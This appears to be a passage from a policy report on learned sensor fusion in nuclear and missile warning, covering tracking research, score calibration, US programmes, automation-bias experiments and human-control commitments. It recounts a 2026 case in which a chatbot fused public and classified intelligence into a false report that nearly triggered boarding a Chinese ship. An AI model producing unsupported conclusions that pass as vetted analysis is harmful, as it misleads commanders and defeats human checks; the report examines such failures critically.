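A system that labels its data by sensor can still lose the record that two sensors agreed. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) describes a tracker that combines an ordinary camera with one that records changes in brightness. Each detection keeps its sensor label, but the tracker assigns at most one detection to each track, so if both cameras detect a car, it uses only the better match. This method is provably no worse than matching one sensor's detections after the other's when measured by total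 matching cost, but that measure doesn't account for agreement between sensors. A missile-warning system that used this method could label a track with only one sensor at each update, even if both satellite and radar had detected the missile.

### Results on drones, cars and simulated targets

De Zan and colleagues found that early fusion detected drones better than late fusion, while late fusion also worked when the images were misaligned. They did not build a version with midway fusion because it would have needed a custom model. They used 300 image pairs for training and 100 for validation, with drones 5 to 60 metres away. A detection rate of 90 percent on 100 images would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a test of this size cannot reliably detect small differences between fusion methods. A geostationary satellite is about 600,000 times as far from its target as the farthest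 drone was from the cameras.

A larger dataset would reduce the statistical uncertainty. *A2A-UAV* (2026) provides 105,263 samples with radar observations of drones, paired with ordinary images, thermal images and radio signals. A flag marks whether radar data are available, so a model can learn to distinguish missing data from an empty radar screen. But a shared identifier already links all observations of the same drone, whereas a warning centre has to work out which plume belongs to which radar track.

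*Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) proposes weighting each camera by its estimated reliability, so that a thermal camera might count for more at night. Recording these weights would add to the provenance, since officers could see that a verdict rested, say, 80 percent on infrared. But the weights would show only how much each sensor influenced the verdict, and a faulty sensor could receive a high weight.

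*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) tested what happens when a sensor fails. The combined tracker kept following objects when either the camera or the radar stopped working, and it missed about 0.25 to 0.30 percent of detections. But a false object on the radar also became a false person in the combined output. The tracker follows an "either" rule, accepting an object that either sensor detects, which suits a robot or car that must avoid hitting people better than it suits strategic warning.

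In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), removing 70 percent of the radar points only slightly worsened distance estimates and did not affect object detection. Adding false radar targets also had little effect. This robustness may mean that the model relies almost entirely on the camera. If so, its output would be close to a single-sensor report, even though it has two inputs.

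Some of the clearest improvements have come from learned data association, which matches detections to tracks. *Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) combines a Kalman-style filter with a neural network that scores every pairing of a track with a detection, using both the usual distance test and learned evidence. Sinkhorn scaling then adjusts the scores so that they add up to one for each track and for each detection, allowing for missed and false detections. The filter updates each track with a weighted average of the possible results and increases the track's variance when those results differ.

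They compared it with other trackers by their GOSPA scores, which add position errors in metres to a penalty of 1 for each missed or false object, so lower is better. PMBM and δ-GLMB are newer classical filters that also estimate whether each object exists, and Track-MT3 is an earlier learned tracker.

| Method | Mean error | Error in the most crowded scenes | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
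| Multiple hypothesis tracking | 1.59 | 2.58 | 89 |
| δ-GLMB | 1.09 | 2.03 | 1,615 |
| PMBM | 1.07 | 1.95 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 | 1.09 | 1.68 | 117 |
| Liu and Dai's filter | 0.88 | 1.65 | 31 |

The new filter was the most accurate and the fastest. In the most crowded scenes, however, it missed an average of 0.76 objects per frame and reported 0.25 false ones, compared with 0.73 and 0.21 for Track-MT3. It located objects better than Track-MT3 but counted them slightly less accurately, which would matter to officers judging the size of an attack.

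The classical filters received the true noise and detection rates, but the comparison also favoured the learned filter by limiting multiple hypothesis tracking to eight hypotheses. Two objects that stay close together can produce that many in three scans. Liu and Dai acknowledge that their filter reduces long-lasting ambiguity to a single estimate, which would be a weakness when a warhead and a decoy fly together for twenty minutes.

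The tests were also far simpler than missile tracking. They used one kind of simulated sensor, at most 16 point-like objects in a square 20 metres across, and ten-second runs. The same simulator generated the training and test scenes, so the results do not show how the filter would handle an unfamiliar weapon.

*Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), supported by Australia's defence research organisation, is closer to military use. Its learned detector found targets among strong sea echoes better than existing methods in all the tested scenarios. The paper leaves closely spaced targets and learned data association for later research, both of which are central to tracking warheads and decoys.

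An enemy could make the data much worse than in most of these tests. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) is about recognising targets from a radar range profile, a graph of how strongly an object reflects at each point along the radar's line of sight. It points out that most existing methods assume the profile contains only the target or mild interference, but deliberate jamming can mask the target's echoes.

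### When a score is a probability

A model's score of 0.97 is a probability only if about 97 percent of the objects that receive it are missiles. A model is calibrated if all its scores match the observed frequencies in this way. Most models use formulas that keep scores between 0 and 1, but this does not make the models calibrated.

Engineers can check calibration by grouping test examples with similar scores and comparing those scores with the fraction that are missiles. Suppose 1,000 tracks score about 0.97, but only 850 are missiles. The model is overconfident, and officers should read its "97 percent" as 85 percent. One correction, called temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Here the constant is about 2, because halving the log-odds of 0.97 gives a score of 0.85. Engineers need to choose the constant using examples outside the training data, since a model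 often fits its training examples too closely.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 1 track in 1,000 is a missile, a model that gives every track a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out the missile.

A model can also lose its calibration when missiles become rarer or more common. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that the US Space Force dealt with some 1,200 false alarms for every real missile event. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated a model on equal numbers of real and false tracks. A score of 0.97 would mean the evidence was 32 times as likely for a real missile as for a false track. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the probability that a track with that score was a real missile would be only 2.6 percent.

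The meaning of the score also depends on the question being asked. If the same evidence were 32 times as likely in a nuclear attack as otherwise, and the prior probability of an attack were 1 in 10 million, the probability of an attack given that evidence would be about 1 in 310,000. An officer who saw only "97%" on a display could mistake a score of how missile-like a track is for the probability of a nuclear war.

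The Space Force can test a model's launch scores because countries regularly launch missiles and space rockets. It has no real nuclear attacks on which to test attack scores. Engineers can simulate attacks, but this only tests whether the scores match frequencies chosen by the simulation's builders. Even for ordinary launches, engineers would need about 3,000 error-free cases with scores of 99.9 percent or more to show with 95 percent confidence that such scores are wrong no more than once in a thousand times.

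### What the United States has proposed

American proposals often discuss nuclear warning, missile defence and space surveillance together, partly because the three share sensors. However, a false track in missile defence might waste an interceptor, while in nuclear warning it could contribute to a decision to launch.

| Proposal | Main use | Data to combine |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Nuclear warning | Several sensors, to check detections by one |
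| Strategic Command, 2025 | Nuclear command and control | Not specified |
| Northrop Grumman's false-track software | Missile warning | Infrared only |
| Defense Innovation Unit, 2026 | Missile defence and space surveillance | Radar, imagery, video and intelligence reports |

In a note to its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, wrote that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and the fusion of several sensors, to "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". The note is attached to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, which recommends that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission did not make the use of AI in these tasks a formal recommendation or explain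 how the fusion should work.

Strategic Command has been similarly general. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The AI section of *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025) covers cybersecurity, situational awareness and the need for data scientists, but names no sensor-fusion programme. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Read literally, "informing" would include missile warning, so a fully automatic warning to the president would break that promise.

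According to the Federation of American Scientists (2025), participants in a 2025 workshop understood that parts of the nuclear command system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. The Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes the AI in early-warning sensors as a simpler kind. Neither account shows that a learned model combines infrared and radar data in ITW/AA.

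The most concrete example in missile warning is Northrop Grumman's software, which uses machine learning to identify false tracks from the SBIRS infrared satellites, based on features such as speed, altitude and movement. Sodders reported that the software had a budget of $5.4 million and was planned for operational acceptance by early 2025. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) described a plan to install it in the satellites' ground stations.

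Supporters mainly argue that machine learning would ease operators' workload. Space Force personnel tracked more than 6,500 possible missile events a month. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in 2024 that more sensitive satellites would produce even more false tracks, making machine learning critical for the people sorting them. Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team in the Space Force competition that funded the software, wanted to reduce what operators had to read so they could focus on the final decision. Stengel said he had never heard of anyone proposing to replace the human operators.

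The case for using this software to help operators is strong. In a test on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, operators would examine about 43 events a day instead of 220, but there would still be about 240 false alarms for every real event.

The model missed no missiles in the test, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because the article does not give the number of real tracks. If real tracks were as common in the test as in normal operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks were real. A model that missed 3.5 percent of missiles would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all 83. The test may have contained many more real tracks, but even a large sample of past launches might not include a new weapon or a missile flying an unusual path.

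How the software handles tracks it considers false also matters. Stengel said it would still show a doubtful track to the operator. Sodders said the aim was to reduce the number of false events presented to operators, which suggests that some would be hidden. An operator can catch the software's mistakes if it only labels or ranks tracks, but if it hides them, a missile that it misclassified might go unnoticed until a radar detected it. The radar remains a separate check because the software uses only infrared data.

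The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has proposed much broader fusion. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, calls for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, data from radar and other sensors, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software should distinguish closely spaced objects, attribute events to particular countries or weapons, and update models of weapon performance. The office hopes to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

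*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the Defense Innovation Unit's project as part of missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The article also mentions partnerships on AI for missile defence between Northrop Grumman and Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI. The unit's description of the project does not mention nuclear warning.

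The software must display data within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. The three-second difference can matter in missile defence, since an object moving at 7 km/s travels 21 kilometres in that time. It would make little difference to a president, because faster software cannot shorten the six-minute wait for radar confirmation in the earlier ICBM example. Software could save more time if officers now spend minutes comparing reports by hand.

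The system must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes, around 200 times as much. A large attack could cause such a burst. Companies must offer software that can handle these bursts. They are not required to prove that it stays stable and responds within two seconds at that rate, but doing so is a competitive advantage.

The Defense Innovation Unit likewise requires "confidence-scored alerts", along with transparent reasoning, data provenance and documentation that would let the government evaluate the models. A demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative test cases is again preferred but not required, and the list of requirements does not mention calibration. A company could therefore meet the requirement for a score without showing that alerts scored "97%" were right 97 percent of the time.

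The alerts are meant to support an analyst in the loop, a human supervisor, or an automated process. Automation may be reasonable for cueing a sensor or preparing an interceptor. But the proposed NORAD system, which would combine ITW/AA tracks with missile defence data and intelligence, shows how information can move between missile defence and nuclear warning. If an alert designed for missile defence reached a nuclear warning centre, its score might arrive without the assumptions and test results that officers would need to interpret it.

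## How people use a fused assessment

An officer who reviews a warning may check the evidence independently or only repeat the software's conclusion. Suppose an officer who always checks independently endorses 95 percent of real attacks and 10 percent of the software's false alarms. An endorsement then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.5. If the officer instead copies the software half the time, they endorse 97.5 percent of real attacks and 55 percent of false alarms, and the factor drops to 1.8. If they copy it nine times in ten, the factor is 1.1, and their endorsement adds almost no evidence of an attack.

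### What the officer can see

| What the officer sees | Errors the officer could catch | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | A faulty sensor, or a radar track matched to the wrong plume | Errors that take more time or skill to find than the officer has |
| A separate verdict from each sensor | A disagreement, or a sensor that sent no data | A mistake in how one sensor's data were processed |
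| One fused verdict | A conflict with what the officer knows from elsewhere | Almost any error in the sensors or the fusion |

An officer who sees only a fused verdict, such as "attack, 97%", can still contribute outside knowledge. Petrov did this in 1983 when he judged five missiles too few for a real attack. But outside knowledge adds evidence only if the software has not already used it.

An officer who records a judgement before seeing the software's score cannot have copied the score. This takes extra time, though the officer could work while the software runs.

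### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily instead of checking other evidence. Relying on good software is not in itself a bias. Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong output, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Undue distrust is the opposite tendency, to reject an output that is more reliable than one's own judgement.

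The experiment closest to a false missile warning tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. In 1998 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues exposed 25 pilots to a series of automation failures, including a false message that an engine was on fire. The other engine indicators were normal, yet every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. An officer with a similar false memory could sincerely tell a conference that a second sensor had confirmed an attack.

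Access to the raw data does not prevent automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists examine mammograms and rate them with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. If all wrong ratings were copied from the suggestions, agreement from one of the most experienced radiologists multiplied the odds that a suggestion was right by only about 1.5, and agreement from one of the least experienced left the odds about the same.

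In the largest experiment on a national-security task, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make officers more prone to automation bias than no course, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

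In experiments from early 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and a chatbot they could consult, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first of three studies, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Defense One (2026) reports that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". However, a wrong answer alone does not show that the person knew the chatbot was wrong.

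By those figures, consulting the chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. A warning centre that used AI could likewise make fewer mistakes overall but lose the human check on those that remained.

In the second experiment, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. People who received unbiased examples found the rule five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, which tended to offer examples that fitted their existing guess. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot had an effect like that of confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An officer who asked a chatbot whether the data fitted an attack might likewise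 become more confident that it did without having better evidence.

Undue distrust arises more simply, from seeing a system make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. Missile-warning crews see many mistakes. Even with Northrop Grumman's software, the expected rate is 240 false alarms for every real event. At that rate, a crew member who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.6 percent of the time but would miss every missile.

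Online volunteers are poor stand-ins for warning officers, who train for the job, work in teams and regularly practise on real launches. The pilots and radiologists are better stand-ins because they were also trained professionals, but their results show only that training does not remove automation bias. The size of the effect could be different in a warning centre. It could be smaller because officers who know the history of false alarms may start out sceptical, or larger because an officer may have to wait six minutes for a radar, while a pilot can check an engine gauge in seconds.

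### The Chinese ship report of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report made with AI. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The case involved an intelligence report rather than missile warning, and no satellite or radar had indicated a launch.

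In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) reports that a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

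Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, learned that the analyst had used a chatbot, and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

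Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying the chatbot "fused together" the two kinds of intelligence. Nothing published indicates that either kind pointed to nuclear components by itself. The conclusion came from the chatbot, but someone reading the finished report could not have seen that, and a commander might have taken the use of two kinds of intelligence as confirmation.

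*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) points out that the error happened under direct human supervision. The analyst passed on the chatbot's conclusion and the commanders passed on the analyst's, so their agreement added little confirmation. The officials who stopped the operation were an independent check because they went back to the evidence. They had time to do so because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 28 kilometres in an hour, whereas the ICBM in the earlier example lands after 32 minutes.

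One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That is an untestable judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding. The Maritime Executive more cautiously expected a significant diplomatic incident.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the account. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Tian Feng, one of the Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times, recommended the traditional discipline of checking information against several sources (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). The chatbot had already drawn on more than one source, so this would have helped only if somebody had checked the sources separately.

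Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter also cited an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data.

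Accounts differ on AI's role in the Minab strike, which hit a school and killed more than 150 people. Agahi presents it as a case of people relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blame people. Both could be partly right if people left old data in a system and others trusted its output. The ship report is the clearer example, because CNN's sources trace the false conclusion to the chatbot.

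CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in selecting targets. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI do require systems to be traceable. Officials could trace this conclusion to a chatbot once they looked, but the report had reached the commanders without any sign that its source needed checking.

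### What the rules on human control cover

American policy on human control of nuclear weapons is older than the ship case. General Cotton's 2025 promise to keep a human "in the loop" repeated a promise made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The second Trump administration has not replaced that review, so it is unclear how firmly the review's wording still binds the Pentagon.

In the defence act passed in December 2024, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This protects the steps after a decision. The Pentagon's wording also covers informing the president. It calls for a human in the loop, as the analyst was in the ship case, but does not specify what that person must be able to see.

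According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. This was a political statement that did not define control or include a means of verification. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and proposes extending it to all nuclear-armed states. The White House's wording does not rule out using AI in the warning that precedes such a decision.

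Suppose a learned model mistakes a research rocket for an attack and displays "97%". An officer who can see only that number endorses it, a commander reports high confidence, and the president orders a launch. Because a human made the decision, the governments could say they had kept the promise made in Lima, even though the president acted on a single machine's mistake.

Messmer also sees a benefit in AI, since software that analyses warning data faster could leave leaders more time to decide and to defuse a crisis. But Messmer worries that operators may lack the time or the information to challenge a wrong output. Faster software would help only with the lack of time, and extra time is of little use to an officer who can see only the score. AI could help with the lack of information if it pointed officers to the evidence they should check. Agahi suggests using it to find unusual patterns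 in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction, which would give an officer a specific reason to doubt a warning.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every country with nuclear weapons to hold new reviews that take AI into account.

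Isabelle Williams argues that the debate about human control is too narrow. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that shapes how leaders interpret a warning. If leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must, it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of. Williams adds that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but both assumptions may fail for AI.

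The proposal would address a gap, since none of the commitments on human control requires anyone to examine how a warning is produced. Its weakness is that a warning centre might update a learned model several times between reviews, and crews might come to trust the model more as it improved. Reviewers would therefore need to set tests that the centre repeats after each major update.

One useful test would measure the people as well as the software. Reviewers could put false fused verdicts into exercises and count how often crews rejected them. Crews would have to reject 29 in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least 90 percent of such errors. The exercises should also include scenarios in which the attack is real but the software scores it too low, because otherwise a crew could pass by rejecting every verdict. Staff would have to run the exercises on separate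 equipment, because simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays in 1979.

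## Does learned fusion erode independent confirmation?

Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, argue that fusing sensor data can undermine dual phenomenology. In its general form, the argument has three premises:

1. Confirmation protects against false alarms only if the sensors err separately and officers can tell their reports apart.
2. Learned fusion either makes the errors coincide or hides which sensor reported what.
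3. Under time pressure, people rely on the fused verdict instead of the separate reports.

If all three are true, a country could own both types of sensor and still lose much of the protection they provide.

### When one strong score carries the verdict

Suppose software scores each sensor's data, with positive numbers for evidence of an attack and negative numbers for evidence against one, and reports an attack when the total exceeds 5. If the infrared data score +8 and the radar data score −1, the total is 7, so the software reports an attack even though the radar data don't confirm it. Requiring each score to exceed 2 would prevent that report.

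Adding the scores is just Bayes' rule if each score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the data multiply the odds of an attack. Here the infrared data multiply the odds by about 3,000 and the radar data divide them by 2.7, so together they multiply the odds by about 1,100. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the best rule for combining yes-or-no reports, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold and gives the most reliable sensors the largest weights. A hand-written formula would therefore also let strong infrared evidence outweigh weak radar evidence against an attack, so the problem is not specific to machine learning.

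A threshold of 5 is also far too low for strategic warning. In a crisis where the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000, a total of 7 gives a probability of only 52 percent. A commander who wanted 99 percent would need a total of 11.5. In the earlier examples, one sensor's report multiplied the odds by 990, which is a score of 6.9. Reaching 11.5 would take two such reports, so Bayesian fusion with a high threshold would require confirmation without a separate rule.

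This safeguard fails if one sensor can reach the threshold of 11.5 alone. A learned model might give infrared data a score of +12 because its training data contained no false alarm that looked similar. But if a test recording or processing fault perfectly imitates an attack once in 10,000 windows, no infrared data can justify a score above about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. If engineers capped each sensor's score at 9, the radar would have to contribute at least 2.5 to reach the threshold, which is much the same as setting a minimum score for each sensor.

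### How much independence confirmation needs

Two sensors can usefully confirm each other without being perfectly independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a weaker condition, under which two sensors err together at most c times as often as they would if independent. In the earlier example, a shared cause behind 1 percent of errors made c about 11, but requiring both sensors to agree still cut false alarms about 90-fold. The argument against fusion therefore depends on c rising a great deal.

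A shared cause may also produce opposite errors in the sensors. The same paper points out that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the camera may miss an object while the lidar detects one that isn't there. If a warning centre requires both sensors to agree, such a pair of errors does not cause a false alarm.

A harder objection is that nobody has published a measurement of c for the existing warning system, so it is unclear how much protection fusion could erode. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows why such measurements are difficult. The paper is about self-driving cars, but the same calculation applies to missile warning.

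Engineers would need about 3 million half-hour windows without an error, or 171 years of data, to show with 95 percent confidence that a system falsely reports an attack in at most one window in a million. If the system has two independent channels, they only need to show that each errs in at most one window in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 error-free windows, or 11 weeks. But proving that the channels are independent enough to justify this shortcut takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

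Engineers can defend the assumption that separate infrared and radar channels fail independently on physical grounds, since a glint of sunlight produces no radar echo. They can't apply that assumption to a single model that combines the raw data, because it has no separate channels. There is also no comparable physical reason to expect two neural networks to fail independently.

### Errors that separately trained models share

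Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, then measured how often both were wrong about the same image. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7 when both were trained on the same data, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two always fail together. Training them on different data reduced it to about 0.6 for both tasks, while changing the network's design made hardly any difference.

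A second warning model would provide little protection if its false alarms had a correlation of 0.6 with the first's. If each model gave a false alarm in 1,000 of every million windows, both would do so together in about 600, so requiring the second to agree would remove only about 40 percent of the first's false alarms.

Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each received handwritten digits from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Infrared and radar data differ far more than two views of a digit, so models trained on them might do better still, though Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not directly apply to physically different sensors. They also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes. Moderate pressure improved the pair's joint accuracy by almost a percentage point, but extreme pressure cut the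 networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 percent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 much larger language models and found shared errors there too. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

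Voting does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two copies of one model both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Pairing two different models reduced the overlap, but choosing them from different companies did not reduce it further. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different AI models often failed on the same inputs, especially unusual ones. Some pairs overlapped much less than others, so choosing pairs carefully could reduce shared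 failures.

The language models in these studies all received the same questions or tasks, whereas an infrared model and a radar model would receive different data. The results are more relevant to a warning centre that asked several models to review one fused data set and treated their agreement as confirmation, which would be like asking two operators to read the same display.

Separate models for each sensor could still make the same error because of their training. If engineers trained two of them on the same simulated launches, and the simulation left out a certain kind of research rocket, both might label that rocket an attack.

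### Models that lean on one sensor

A model with two inputs may rely almost entirely on one of them, as the camera-radar system for cars may have done. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that joint training tends to make models depend on whichever input they learn from fastest. In an experiment on recognising emotions from sound and video, *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) found that the combined model beat its own audio and video branches, but each branch performed worse than a model trained on that input alone.

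The effect can be extreme. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFusion, a well-known system for detecting objects around a car with cameras and lidar. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.669 with both sensors, 0.564 with lidar alone and 0.011 with cameras alone. Locating objects in three dimensions is harder with cameras than with lidar, which explains part of the gap. But another system, UniBEV, scored 0.350 with cameras alone, so the images contained much more usable information than BEVFusion extracted without lidar.

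Something similar could happen in missile warning. If the training data nearly always included a clear infrared detection, a model could classify almost every example correctly from the infrared data alone, and training would hardly adjust the weights for radar.

Weighting each sensor by its estimated reliability may not help. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* that a widely used method barely responded to mild noise and still gave considerable weight to severely corrupted data. They measure reliance on an input more directly, by removing it and checking how much the output changes.

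Engineers can reduce a model's reliance on one sensor by randomly withholding data during training. *MambaFusion* (2026), another detection system for cars, was trained this way and kept 87.9 percent of its overall score without cameras and 79.7 percent without lidar. Essl and colleagues used a similar method to raise BEVFusion's camera-only precision from 0.011 to 0.200.

This remedy suits cars better than strategic warning, because a model that works well with either sensor alone is also more likely to report an attack based on evidence from only one.

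### Whether fusion hides the source

Even if the sensors' errors remain independent, officers need to know which sensor reported what. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. Detecting and diagnosing the fault takes separate software. In nuclear warning, the disagreement between sensors that fusion hides could be an officer's best sign of a false alarm.

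However, learned systems do not always hide the source. They can be designed to display a verdict for each sensor, and a conventional Kalman filter can also merge two conflicting reports into one position. The second premise is therefore too broad.

Designers still have a reason to choose systems that hide the source. In the small drone experiment by De Zan and colleagues, early fusion found 83 percent of the drones and late fusion found 77 percent. A team judged only on detection would pick early fusion, and missile-warning designers might be tempted to do the same if their tests showed a similar advantage.

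### Whether people would rely on the fused verdict

In the earlier example of an ICBM, the infrared satellites report at minute 2, but the radar cannot detect the missile until minute 8. Any fused verdict displayed at minute 3 must therefore rest on infrared data alone, however many sensors feed the software. A leader who acted on "97%" at that moment would act five minutes sooner than one who waited for the radar, but without its independent confirmation.

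Richter and Tom expect that operators under this pressure may rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. Experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but nobody has reported observing it in a nuclear warning centre.

The problem also predates AI. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the existing system leaves decision-makers "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". If Garwin is right, learned fusion would worsen an existing weakness.

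Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, doubts the argument that faster software would leave people more time to check, because checking a machine's answer may use up the time the machine saved. If software compared the reports two minutes faster than officers could, but its answer took three minutes to verify, the officers would lose a minute or skip the check. Tamburrini adds that neural networks are especially hard to check because they may classify data using features that mean nothing to a person.

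This objection is strongest when the display shows only a fused score. An officer could check the display in seconds if it showed each sensor's report, such as "infrared: launch detected; radar: missile not yet above the horizon". Whether the fused verdict displaces the separate reports therefore depends partly on whether the display includes them.

### Why China may lack a two-sensor safeguard

Richter and Tom apply the argument to China in an April 2026 analysis. They accept that China has the hardware for dual phenomenology, since it has built large warning radars and infrared satellites. But they think it probably lacks the safeguard, for three main reasons.

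China's published strategy emphasises speed. A 2015 government white paper gave priority to early warning and rapid response, and the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, called for keeping land-based missiles on high alert but said very little about false alarms. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections. More recently, an official at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

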